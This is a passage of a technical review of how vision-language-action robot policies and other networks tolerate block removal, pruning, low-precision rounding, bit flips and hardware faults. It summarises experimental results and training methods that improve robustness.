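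The score is also a linear estimate of a very large change, and it estimates the immediate damage rather than the damage that remains after retraining. Whether it picks the right blocks therefore has to be tested by experiment. When Sun and colleagues removed 16 of the 18 language blocks in $\pi_{0.5}$, GateProbe kept the first and sixth, and the success rate after fine-tuning was 92.2%. Rules based on weight size or on how little a block changes the vector's direction kept the last two, and the success rate was 81.9%.

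However, simply keeping the first and last blocks gave 91.0%. With half the blocks removed, GateProbe reached 94.0%, compared with 93.3% for removing every second block. The policy scored 88.7% with only the first block left and 83.8% with only the last. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the first block. The bit-flip searches in OpenVLA also found the most harmful bits in an early language block, although that model has a different backbone.

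### Immediate and lasting damage

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of a fully trained OpenVLA-OFT without retraining it. On LIBERO-Goal, with 50 trials per condition, the intact policy scored 98%:

| Removed, without retraining | Success |
|---|---|
| 4 of 32 language blocks | 78% |
| 8 of 32 language blocks | 18% |
| Attention layers in 8 blocks | 98% |
| MLPs in 4 blocks | 0% |

With retraining, the policy scored 100% after losing 16 blocks and 90% after losing 30. These scores aren't directly comparable with those obtained without retraining, because the retrained versions used a different choice of blocks. Without retraining, the researchers removed the parts that changed the vector's direction least. They ranked whole blocks and MLPs separately, which may explain why removing four MLPs was worse than removing four whole blocks, including their MLPs.

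Before retraining, success depends heavily on which blocks are removed. *AutoPruner* (2026) compares two ways of removing eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. Without retraining, the model succeeded 85.8% of the time after losing the eight layers that least affected the action, but only 13.8% after losing eight consecutive layers. After retraining, removing consecutive layers gave the higher success rate, so success before retraining is a poor guide to success afterward.

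A block can also look essential simply because too little of the model was retrained after its removal. With 16 layers removed, *AutoPruner* reports 85.5% success on LIBERO-Object when only a small set of added weights was trained, and 98.0% when the action head and the layers that read the arm's position were trained as well.

A hardware fault is more like removing blocks without retraining, since the robot can't retrain between one camera image and the next. Some consequences also appear only in closed loop. With four blocks removed and no retraining, OpenVLA-OFT computed each action about 5% faster but took longer overall. It needed 46% more steps over all the trials, largely because failed attempts ran until the time limit.

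### How much language the tasks need

Sun and colleagues suggest that language blocks are easy to remove because current benchmarks demand little language understanding, which is plausible. LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, so a policy fine-tuned on its 40 tasks may only need to tell 40 stock sentences apart. Most policies tested by Grant and colleagues did use the instruction, since they failed when filler words replaced it. But recognizing a familiar sentence should require far fewer weights than the billions in a language model.

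The backbone also processes the camera images, however, so "language blocks" is a somewhat misleading name. LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, varies the scene and the instructions in seven ways. These are some of the results for $\pi_{0.5}$ after fine-tuning:

| Language blocks removed (of 18) | All variations | Arm's starting position | Instruction wording | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
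| 0 | 81.4% | 60.3% | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| 9 | 77.6% | 49.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |
| 12 | 73.0% | 43.0% | 59.7% | 78.3% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 36.1% | 61.0% | 72.0% |

The largest loss came from changing the arm's starting position, which doesn't involve language. Sun and colleagues accept that the removed blocks also helped the policy cope with physical changes. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, removing half the blocks lowered performance by 0.6 percentage points in the easy version and 6.6 in the randomized one.

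The suites differ in a way that the averages don't show and that supports the claim about language. With 12 blocks removed, success on reworded instructions fell from 62.9% to 44.1% in LIBERO-Goal, where the goal differs from task to task, but only from 72.1% to 70.3% in LIBERO-Spatial. The missing blocks seem to matter more when the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. Instructions that combine familiar words in new ways would be a better test.

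*SPAR* (2026) narrowed layers instead of removing them and found a similar loss in performance that barely showed on the standard benchmark. One compressed policy nearly matched the original on standard LIBERO but scored 78.20% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 84.45% for the original. The most heavily compressed policy did particularly poorly with new starting positions and reworded instructions.

Sun and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm that sorted soft parcels, with 60 grasps per condition. When it moved parcels from a wire container to a conveyor, the intact policy succeeded in 63.3% of grasps, compared with 65.0% with half the language blocks removed and 55.0% with only two of the 18 left. When it moved parcels from a box to slots beside it, the corresponding rates were 75.0%, 71.7% and 66.7%.

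Under green light, the success rate of the version with two blocks fell to 35%, compared with 50% for the intact policy. With the container removed, the rates were 40% and 60%. Each policy made only 20 grasps per condition, so the green-light rates represent 7 and 10 successes, with 95% intervals of 15% to 59% and 27% to 73%. Even under normal conditions, the smaller policy succeeded in 73 of 120 grasps across the two layouts and the intact one in 83 of 120, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot results agree with LIBERO-Plus but would be weak evidence by themselves.

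### Setting individual weights to zero

Engineers can also prune individual weights across the whole network. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a pattern that lets some GPUs compute faster. They did not retrain the models. One pruning rule, Magnitude, removes the smallest weights, while another, Wanda, also accounts for the usual size of each weight's inputs.

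| Condition | OpenVLA success | OpenVLA unsafe | NaVILA success | NaVILA unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 85.2% | 33.4% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| Magnitude | 0% | 46.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Wanda | 0% | 51.6% | 0% | 46.0% |

NaVILA is a VLA model that guides legged robots through buildings. A NaVILA trial counts as unsafe if there is a collision. An OpenVLA trial counts as unsafe if there is a collision, a joint comes close to its limit, an object moves faster than a metre per second, or the arm leaves its normal workspace. By this strict standard, the intact OpenVLA was unsafe in a third of trials.

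The vision layers were again fragile for their size. Pruning only OpenVLA's language backbone reduced its success rate by 54.0 percentage points, and pruning only its vision encoders reduced it by 27.8. But the encoders have about a ninth as many weights, so the loss per weight was nearly five times as large. In NaVILA, even the total loss was larger for the vision encoder, at 40 points compared with 20 for the language backbone.

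To repair the damage, Jabbour and colleagues compute the difference between the original and pruned weights, $W_{\text{gap}} = W - W_{\text{pruned}}$. They approximate it with two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, that keep its strongest directions. The repaired layer computes

$$y = W_{\text{pruned}}\,x + A(B^{\top}x).$$

This correction, called GLUESTICK, needs no retraining but uses some of the memory that pruning saved. With a pruned language backbone and 500 directions restored, OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 31.2% to 60.2%. NaVILA's rose from 23% to 44%, a full recovery. WorldVLA, the third model tested, stayed at zero on LIBERO-Long.

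The correction restored safety more fully than task success, and many repaired policies still failed. Averaged over OpenVLA and WorldVLA on LIBERO, pruning the language backbone raised the share of unsafe trials by 8.4 percentage points, but with the correction the share was only 1.5 points above the unpruned level.

The same pattern appeared on a real humanoid, a Unitree G1 whose task was to pick up an apple and put it in a bin. Pruning reduced its successes from 9 in 10 to none and made 9 of the 10 trials unsafe, often because the arm hit the table or the robot's own body. With the correction, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and showed no unsafe behaviour.

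Jabbour and colleagues attribute the fragility to how information is spread through the weights. In ordinary language models, a few directions account for much of each weight matrix, so removing small weights mostly discards unimportant detail. OpenVLA's weight matrices are spread more evenly across directions. As support for this explanation, they found that pruning did the most harm in the layers where robot training had changed this spread the most.

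Closed-loop operation probably also helps explain why pruning hurt OpenVLA more than a vision-language model. Setting half the weights to zero lowered the vision-language model's score on questions about documents from 93.88 to 88.16, but lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 85.2% to 31.8%. Unlike answering a document question, completing a robot task requires many good actions in a row. If pruning added just a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 200 steps, 63% of trials would fail.

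### Rounding every weight

The INT8 networks in the bit-flip experiments used per-channel scales, so each row of weights had its own scale, set by the largest weight in the row. Rounding moves each weight by at most half the scale. In a four-bit format that runs from −7 to 7, the scale is one seventh of the largest weight.

A single large weight can therefore reduce the precision of every other weight in its row. If the largest weight in a row is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, and weights of 0.04 and −0.03 both become zero. Group-wise scales avoid this by giving each short run of weights its own scale. In a group whose largest weight is 0.07, the scale is 0.01, and the format stores 0.04 and −0.03 exactly. One 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds only a quarter of a bit per weight.

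With INT4 weights, $\pi_0$'s performance depended on whether the weights were scaled per channel or in groups. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports 10.0% success with per-channel INT4 weights and no faults, down from 56.7% with INT8. Group-wise INT4 preserved performance, though the study gives no success rate for it. The original OpenVLA's success rate fell much less, from 88.9% with INT8 to 76.7% with per-channel INT4. The researchers attribute $\pi_0$'s collapse to rounding errors that accumulate over its refinement steps.

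For OpenVLA, the damage from both pruning and rounding follows the overall size of the change. The middle column below gives a rough estimate of the squared error as a share of the total squared weight, assuming that the weights follow a bell curve and the largest in each row is four standard deviations from zero.

| Change to the weights | Squared error | OpenVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 rounding | 0.01% | 84.8% |
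| Smallest 30% set to zero | 1.5% | 80.8% |
| INT4 rounding, per channel | 2.7% | 76.7% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 7% | 31.8% |
| Smallest 70% set to zero | 22% | 1.2% |

The success rates come from two studies with slightly different baselines, and the pruned versions used Wanda, which doesn't choose the weights to remove by size alone. The pattern still suggests a limit of a few percent beyond which OpenVLA fails quickly.

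### Which parts need more precision

Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *QuantVLA*, tested which parts of two VLA models tolerate four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. These are their success rates before any correction:

| Part in low precision | $\pi_{0.5}$, all suites | $\pi_{0.5}$, Long | GR00T N1.5, all suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| Language backbone | 96.5% | 92.0% | 84.5% |
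| Action head | 71.6% | 39.0% | 83.0% |
| Both | 76.3% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Backbone and the action head's MLPs | 95.4% | 92.0% | 82.5% |

In $\pi_{0.5}$, nearly all the damage came from the attention layers of the action head. Attention turns scores into shares with an exponential function, so it is sensitive to the gap between scores. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give shares of 88% and 12%, but if rounding errors widen the gap by a quarter, the shares become 92% and 8%. Errors can also change the magnitude of the attention layer's output, which then affects the normalization in later blocks.

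Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the action head's attention layers in 16-bit floating point and leave the vision encoder unquantized. They also add one factor per attention head to correct the spread of the scores, and one per layer to correct the strength of the output. With these changes, the success rate was 97.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 88.0% for GR00T. Judging from the published percentages, this is only four more successes in 800 trials than at full precision for $\pi_{0.5}$, and three more in 200 for GR00T, so the method matches full precision rather than improving on it. It reduces the memory for the backbone and action head of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 4.27 to 1.28 gigabytes.

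The attention layers don't always need high precision, though. In *HoloQ-VLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stored both weights and activations in four bits throughout the backbone and the action head, and reported 98.0% success for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 87.8% for GR00T. They argue that earlier methods failed because a few very large values set the scale and left too little precision for the rest.

Their solution is to rotate the numbers before rounding. For any rotation $R$,

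$$XW = (XR)(R^{\top}W),$$

so the layer's exact output stays the same. But rotating the activations (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which lowers the largest value and allows a smaller scale. With more numbers, the reduction can be much greater. One rotation suits the weights and another the activations, so Wang, Li and colleagues combine the two. They also use a separate scale for each refinement step because the size of the activations changes from step to step.

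Other methods distribute precision differently. *QVLA* (2026) gives more bits to the channels that affect the action most in OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and can remove the least important channels. *ActQuant* (2026) assigns one bit width to each weight matrix, which is easier for hardware to handle, and tunes the scales of small blocks within the matrix. It quantizes only the backbone's weights, to fewer than four bits, and leaves the action head and all activations at 16 bits.

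*BitVLA* (2025) lowers precision the most, restricting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 (about 1.58 bits). Its language model was trained with such weights from the start, so it had already adapted to them. The vision encoder began at full precision and was converted using a full-precision copy as a guide. Its activations remain at eight bits.

Lowering numerical precision doesn't always make a robot faster. Sun and colleagues found that INT4 reduced OpenVLA-OFT's memory use from 14.40 to 4.71 gigabytes but increased the time per action from 225 to 370 milliseconds on a GPU without special software for four-bit arithmetic. The INT4 version succeeded in 94% of 50 trials, compared with 98% at full precision.

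### Rounding tolerance and fault tolerance

A policy that tolerates rounding doesn't necessarily tolerate selected bit flips. Rounding to per-channel INT4 ruined $\pi_0$ but not OpenVLA, yet $\pi_0$ withstood far more selected flips than OpenVLA did. Group-wise scales fixed $\pi_0$'s rounding problem, but the policy still failed at about 100 selected flips, as it had in INT8.

The size of the errors can't explain why OpenVLA tolerates INT4 rounding in every row of the network, while two selected bit flips stop it completely. If rounding errors are independent, INT4 rounding typically shifts a language model output that combines 4,096 inputs of similar size by about 18 steps. The worst single flip in a four-bit weight shifts that output by 8. Rounding errors, like random flips, mostly cancel, while the effects of selected flips add up.

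Rounding is a better guide to the effect of random flips. According to the formula from Bacellar and colleagues, random flips in INT8 weights cause as much squared error as INT8 rounding when the bit error rate is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The 300 random flips that OpenVLA tolerated correspond to a rate of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, so they added only about a thousandth of the squared error that rounding had already introduced. It is therefore unsurprising that they did little harm.

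The same reasoning probably overestimates how many bit flips a policy can tolerate. It implies that a policy that still works after INT4 rounding should also work with a bit error rate of about one in a thousand in INT8 weights. But bit flips produce a few large errors instead of many small ones, and normalization handles large errors poorly. An engineer would need to inject faults at that rate to find out.

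A block that a policy can do without may still cause serious harm when damaged. Three selected bit flips in one early language block stopped the original OpenVLA, even though its close relative OpenVLA-OFT could lose half its language blocks and recover. Unlike a removed block, a damaged one keeps adding a wrong contribution that the rest of the network has not been trained to compensate for. Removing blocks leaves fewer bits for random faults to hit, about 44.5% fewer in the half-size OpenVLA-OFT. But the remaining bits may matter more, and none of these compression studies measured this.

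## Training and network design that lower sensitivity

Training a network with internal errors can teach it to tolerate them. One navigation network trained this way still guided a simulated drone to its goal in three-quarters of flights when 1% of its stored bits were wrong. Other methods flatten the loss around the trained weights, or constrain a network's memory so that errors in it die out. Their developers tested these methods on new instructions and new obstacle courses, but not on damaged networks.

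### Training with bit errors

*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) studies how to run a drone's processor at a voltage so low that some of its memory cells fail. At a given voltage, the same cells fail on every read and write, so repeating a calculation doesn't help. Error-correcting memory doesn't always help either, because one stored word can contain several wrong bits.

The policy is the small network from the earlier drone experiments, which scores each possible action by its expected future reward. The drone has to reach a goal without hitting anything, and training repeats these steps:

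1. The drone acts in a simulator, usually taking the highest-scoring action. The program stores each state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and makes a clean pass. It computes a target for each score,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-),$$

where $Q$ is the network's score, $\gamma$ discounts future reward and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights $\theta$. The gradient $\Delta$ of the squared difference between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and $y$ gives the direction in which to change the weights.

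3. The program rounds both sets of weights to eight bits, flips each bit with probability $p$, and repeats the calculation with the damaged weights. This gives another gradient, $\tilde\Delta$.
4. It applies both gradients to the undamaged weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha(\Delta + \tilde\Delta).$$

5. At regular intervals, it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

*BERRY* calls the combination an average, but its formula is a sum, which differs only by a factor of two in the step size $\alpha$. The clean gradient keeps the policy useful on hardware without errors, and the other gradient moves the weights toward values that still work after random flips.

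The researchers tested each error rate with 500 different sets of errors:

| Bit error rate | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The weights take up 1.1 megabytes, so these rates correspond to about 900 to 90,000 wrong bits. Robustness caused no measurable loss of performance on error-free hardware.

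The robustness gained by training with random bit flips also carried over to kinds of errors absent from training. A policy trained with a flip rate of 0.5% succeeded in 81.8% of flights when tested with an error pattern measured on a real chip, at an error rate of 0.32%. The wrong bits in that pattern lined up in columns and were mostly zeros that had become ones. This result is encouraging because real hardware errors often come in regular patterns, but the tests didn't include flips selected to do the most harm.

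### Energy and flight time

The rotors use about 93.5% of the small drone's power and the processor only 6.5%, so even a processor that used no energy would save little directly. Most of the benefit of a more efficient processor comes from producing less heat. A cooler processor needs a smaller heatsink, which makes the drone lighter, so it accelerates faster and finishes sooner.

These are the results with error training, where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest voltage at which the memory makes no errors:

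| Voltage | Bit error rate | Success | Flight distance | Energy per flight | Missions per battery charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 0 | 88.4% | 14.9 m | 53.2 J | 55.4 |
| 0.80 $V_{\min}$ | 0.002% | 88.6% | 14.9 m | 45.8 J | 64.4 |
| 0.77 $V_{\min}$ | 0.025% | 88.4% | 14.9 m | 44.9 J | 65.6 |
| 0.73 $V_{\min}$ | 0.5% | 79.0% | 18.0 m | 53.0 J | 49.7 |
| 0.68 $V_{\min}$ | 5.8% | 63.2% | 21.8 m | 62.0 J | 34.0 |

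At the best voltage, each flight used 15.6% less energy, and the drone completed 18.5% more missions per charge. At lower voltages, the policy still succeeded most of the time but took detours that cancelled the energy savings.

Only part of the gain is due to the training, because an ordinary policy could also run without errors at $V_{\min}$. Compared with operation at that voltage, *BERRY* reports 10.95% less flight energy and 11.99% more missions. It also reports a 2.04-fold saving in processing energy, but energy scales with the square of the voltage, which implies a saving of only about 1.7-fold. This discrepancy makes the flight-energy and mission gains somewhat uncertain too. All the flights were simulated.

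The drone can also continue training on its own faulty chip. Since the same memory cells always fail, the policy can adapt to those particular errors. With a larger drone at 0.70 $V_{\min}$, 6,000 steps of this training raised success from 63.8% to 84.8%, close to the ordinary policy's 85.2% at 1 volt. The extra training used 2,711 joules. Each later flight used about 40 joules less than at 1 volt, so the savings would offset the training energy after roughly 70 flights. Compared with running the offline-trained policy at 0.77 $V_{\min}$, offsetting it would take about 260 flights.

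Later low-voltage research has studied much larger networks, such as the Minecraft planner in the CREATE experiments. Researchers have since applied training under faults to language models with up to 930 million weights.

### More exploration after a fault

Faults can also corrupt a policy during training. An agent that learns by trial and error takes many random actions at first and fewer as its policy improves. If a fault occurs late in training, the agent may take too few random actions to discover that another choice is now better. In their 2021 study of learned navigation, Wan and colleagues proposed using a drop in reward to detect the damage, then making the agent explore more.

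If the total reward drops by more than 25% within 50 episodes, the program assumes a transient fault and raises the share of random actions:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} + \alpha\,\min(f_r,\ f_r f_t).$$

Here $f_r$ is the drop as a fraction of the maximum reward, and $f_t$ is the number of episodes so far divided by 100, the number of episodes normal training needs to converge. For the neural network, $\alpha$ is 0.4. If the agent loses half of the maximum reward in episode 500, the share of random actions rises by 20 percentage points. The same loss in episode 50 raises it by only 10 points, since the agent is still exploring a lot.

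If the reward is still below half its maximum once exploration has settled, the program treats this as a sign of a permanent fault. It then resets exploration to its starting level and lets it decline more slowly, doubling the slowdown each time the problem recurs.

On the grid task, with a bit error rate of about 1% in one episode out of 1,000, the success rates after training were:

| Time of the fault | Lookup table, before and after the change | Neural network, before and after the change |
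|---|---|---|
| Episodes 700–800 | 51%, 90% | 81%, 95% |
| Episodes 800–900 | 35%, 70% | 68%, 82% |
| Episodes 900–1,000 | 30%, 40% | 58%, 69% |

The adjustment helped least when faults occurred late, with little training left. Wan and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% for permanent faults. They tested the method on the grid but not on the drone. Random actions are harmless on a grid but can break something on a physical robot. The method also can't help a policy that has finished learning, as most VLA models in use have.

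### Average and worst-case errors in the weights

Training with random errors lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of the weights. It's also possible to lower the maximum loss in that neighbourhood. Near a minimum, where the slope of the loss $L$ is zero, the two are approximately

$$E[L(\theta+\epsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}.$$

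In the average, $\epsilon$ is a random change with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight, while in the maximum it is any change of length at most $\rho$. The $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss along its main directions. A minimum is flat if these curvatures are small, and then neither random nor worst-case changes to the weights increase the loss much.

Reducing average harm and reducing worst-case harm can still lead to different networks. Suppose the loss has 1,000 main directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 0.1. A change of a given length does 500 times as much harm in the worst direction as in a random one. Training could reduce the curvature of the other 999 directions to zero, which would halve the average harm but leave the worst case unchanged. This is one reason robustness to random flips, as in the drone, doesn't imply robustness to selected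 ones.

A flatter loss also limits how much a small perturbation $\epsilon$ changes the policy's actions. If the policy fits its demonstrations almost perfectly and the loss is half the squared error of the action, the average squared change in the action is about $\epsilon^{\top}H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. This is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The approximation holds only for small perturbations and for images like those in training. The link is looser for flow-matching heads because their loss measures error in the direction of each refinement step, not in the finished action.

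A cruder bound holds for errors of any size. In a plain network whose layers multiply by a matrix $W_l$ and then apply a function such as $\max(0,y)$, an error $\Delta W_k$ in one layer changes the output by at most

$$\lVert\delta y\rVert \le \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_k\rVert \prod_{l \ne k}\lVert W_l\rVert,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the bound allows for a 512-fold increase through the nine undamaged layers. Real vectors rarely line up with the direction of greatest stretch in every layer, so the true error is usually far smaller. Such a bound is safe but too loose to be of much use for a deep network.

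### From a bound on one action to a whole task

A tight bound on the error in each action guarantees little about a task without some knowledge of the feedback loop. In the linear model of the loop, each step multiplies the arm's deviation by $a$. To keep the deviation under 5 mm for 200 steps, an error that recurs at every step must stay below 0.10 mm if $a$ is 0.98, but below 0.002 mm if $a$ is 1.02. Measuring $a$ on the healthy robot isn't enough, because $a$ depends partly on the damaged network.

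Discrete action tokens allow a stronger conclusion. If the highest score leads the next by more than twice the amount by which the fault can change any score, the damaged network chooses the same token as the healthy one. In a deterministic simulator, the arm then makes the same movement and the next image is the same. If the lead is large enough for every choice in a healthy run, the damaged run is therefore identical, and the images recorded in the healthy run are enough to prove it. OpenVLA makes seven choices per action, or 1,400 in 200 steps, and the proof fails if the lead is too small in even one of them.

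### Sharpness-aware training of VLA models

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains for the worst case by approximating it at every step. It first finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ that way:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}.$$

It then computes the gradient at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$ and uses it to update the original weights. For example, if the gradient at $\theta$ is (3, 4) and $\rho$ is 0.1, the temporary change $\hat\epsilon$ is (0.06, 0.08). The procedure needs two gradients per update instead of one.

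Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used SAM to fine-tune $\pi_{0.5}$ on 40 LIBERO tasks, aiming to stop the policy from ignoring its instructions. A policy that has learned to pick up the cream cheese in a certain scene, for example, may do so again when told to pick up the butter. On three benchmarks with familiar scenes and new instructions, SAM raised success by 60.2%, 55.9% and 217% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. It also improved OpenVLA-OFT.

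Their sharpness measurements are closer to a fault test. They define sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a distance $\rho$ of the trained weights, divided by one plus the loss at those weights. SAM lowered sharpness, so the loss became less sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes in the weights. The action head was the sharpest part of the model, which agrees with the bit-flip searches that found most of the harmful bits near the output of the flow-matching policies. Even so, applying SAM to the whole model worked better than applying it to selected parts.

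All the success rates were measured on intact networks, so they don't show whether a flatter policy still works after bit flips. SAM slightly changes all the weights during training, whereas flipping a sign bit in INT8 changes a single weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its row. The loss may be flat near the trained weights but steep at that distance. Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ with and without SAM, then running the same bit-flip search on both versions, would show whether SAM makes the policy less sensitive to bit flips.

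### Policies with memory

In a policy with memory, an activation error can persist or even grow unless the memory is stable. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues studied this kind of stability in 2020, using a network with a linear memory. Its state $x$ follows

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu,$$

where $u$ is the processed sensor input. An error in $x$ evolves according to $A$ alone. It dies out if all the eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, and grows if any has a positive one.

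In *Gershgorin Loss Stabilizes the Recurrent Neural Network Compartment*, they use a classical theorem to push the eigenvalues in the right direction. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of discs. Disc $i$ is centred on the diagonal entry $A_{ii}$, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If every disc lies to the left of zero, so do all the eigenvalues. The training loss penalises each disc that extends too far:

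$$L_{gc} = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\ A_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}\lvert A_{ij}\rvert + \varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The discs reach as far as $-1+2 = 1$ and $-0.5+1 = 0.5$, so the loss is $1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7$. The eigenvalues are 0.69 and −2.19, and the positive one makes the memory unstable. All four entries have a gradient of 1, so a step of size 0.5 lowers each by 0.5:

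$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are now −0.35 and −2.15. After ten units of time, the slowest-fading error has shrunk to 3% of its initial size. With the original matrix, an error could have grown about 950-fold in the same time.

The loss is still 0.1 because the first disc touches zero, even though the memory is already stable. To avoid constraining the network unnecessarily, the training program checks the eigenvalues after each ordinary update and applies the extra loss only if the memory is unstable.

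This kind of stability protects against errors in the memory's contents but not necessarily against errors in its weights. If a fault raises the 0.5 in the example to 1.5, one eigenvalue becomes 0.27 and the memory is unstable again. But if $L_{gc}$ is zero, every disc stops at least $\varepsilon$ short of zero, so an error smaller than $\varepsilon$ in a single entry of $A$ can't make the memory unstable.

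Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that steered around obstacles using a laser scanner. The whole network learned from 20 recorded drives, which the researchers had cut into pieces of 3.2 seconds. The table gives the number of obstacles that the robot passed on five new courses:

| Type of memory | Obstacles passed, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Linear, without the Gershgorin loss | 0 |
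| Linear, with the Gershgorin loss | 15 |
| LSTM (a standard nonlinear memory) | 15 |
| Continuous-time nonlinear memory | 16 |

Without the extra loss, the linear network learned the short pieces just as well, but its state grew without limit on longer drives. This suggests that small disturbances in memory can make a policy fail even if it performs well on short recordings, though the experiments did not inject any faults. In nonlinear networks, clipping the state to a fixed range is a simpler way to stop the growth. Instability was less harmful on a simulated running task, where the network without the loss also had a positive eigenvalue but averaged 2,637 points, against 2,721 with the loss.

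A network that forgets errors quickly also loses useful information at the same rate. In a memory that updates step by step, an eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves only 0.1% of both an error and anything the robot needs to remember after ten steps, while an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 90% of both. *R-FORCE* (2020), which concerns recurrent networks in general, recommends keeping the eigenvalues inside the stable region, with several near its edge, so that activity doesn't vanish.

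A stable memory doesn't make the whole robot stable, and Lechner and colleagues don't claim to prove that it does. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) gives a counterexample. In its model of an agent acting on its surroundings, the loop can be unstable even when all the recurrent weights are zero and the network therefore has no memory. The loop's eigenvalues are then $1 \pm \sqrt{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ depends on how the agent's output responds to its input. With $\sigma = -0.04$, the oscillation grows by a factor of about 1.02 at each step, or about 50-fold over 200 steps.

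### A worm's nervous system as a robot's memory

Another approach bases the policy's memory on an animal's neural circuits. In an early example, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu adapted the touch-reflex circuit of the worm *C. elegans* to balance a pendulum and park a small rover (*Neuronal Circuit Policies*, 2018). Qian, Zhang and colleagues placed a detailed simulation of 136 of the worm's neurons, with 1,901 connections, in the middle of a policy for a robot arm (*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, September 2026).

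A small vision network turns four camera images into 15 numbers, which drive the circuit's sensory neurons as electric currents. A decoder combines the voltages of 80 motor neurons with visual features and outputs eight actions, and the robot executes four of them. Training changes only the parts around the circuit and leaves the circuit's connections as they are in the worm model.

On a real arm that had to push a cup, the researchers compared this policy with an action-chunking transformer (ACT) and a diffusion policy, in 20 trials per condition:

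| Condition | Worm circuit | ACT | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Three lights off | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Objects moved | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The worm circuit also succeeded in 15 or 16 trials when the images were noisy or the background was green. With the lights off, its advantage over the diffusion policy is clear, but its advantage over ACT is borderline with so few trials. Qian and colleagues left out a fourth policy because they considered its 13 successes under normal conditions too few, although they kept the diffusion policy, which had 14.

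All of these disturbances affect the camera image or the scene. Inside the network, the circuit's activity strayed much less from its normal path under image noise than the activity of other networks used in its place. This shows how the internal state responds to a bad input, but not whether it recovers from an error of its own. Replacing the circuit with another network doesn't test its response to faults either, because the parts around each replacement were newly trained. Training doesn't alter the circuit's connections, but a memory error still could.

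An experimenter could easily test the response to internal perturbation in simulation by shifting the voltage of a few neurons halfway through a push and recording how long the neurons' activity and the arm take to return to their normal paths.

### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) report the largest of these experiments. They trained thousands of language models, with 8 million to 930 million weights, on simulated hardware that makes arithmetic errors. For every text sequence, the simulation set random blocks of four numbers in the matrix products to zero, with a probability $p$ of up to 20%.

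Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly on the faulty hardware, and with enough faults, more training data could even make them worse. Models trained with faults lost almost nothing until the fault rate exceeded the rate in training. To measure the cost of this robustness, McCourt and colleagues ask how many weights $\eta$ an ordinary model on perfect hardware needs to match a fault-trained model with $N$ weights. Within the range of their experiments, the useful share follows

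$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} \approx -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is a reference size and the $c$'s depend on the fault rate. The share falls at first as models grow, then rises again. If the models protected themselves simply by keeping several copies of everything, it should keep falling towards zero. The researchers therefore suspect that large models learn a more efficient kind of error correction.

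That conclusion is still tentative. The rise depends on the curved term $c_2$, and the researchers fitted a curve to the performance of the fault-trained models but a straight line to that of the comparison models. They say the trend is also visible in the raw data. It is unknown whether the trend continues at commercial model sizes, and they estimate that testing this would take about 100 million GPU-hours.

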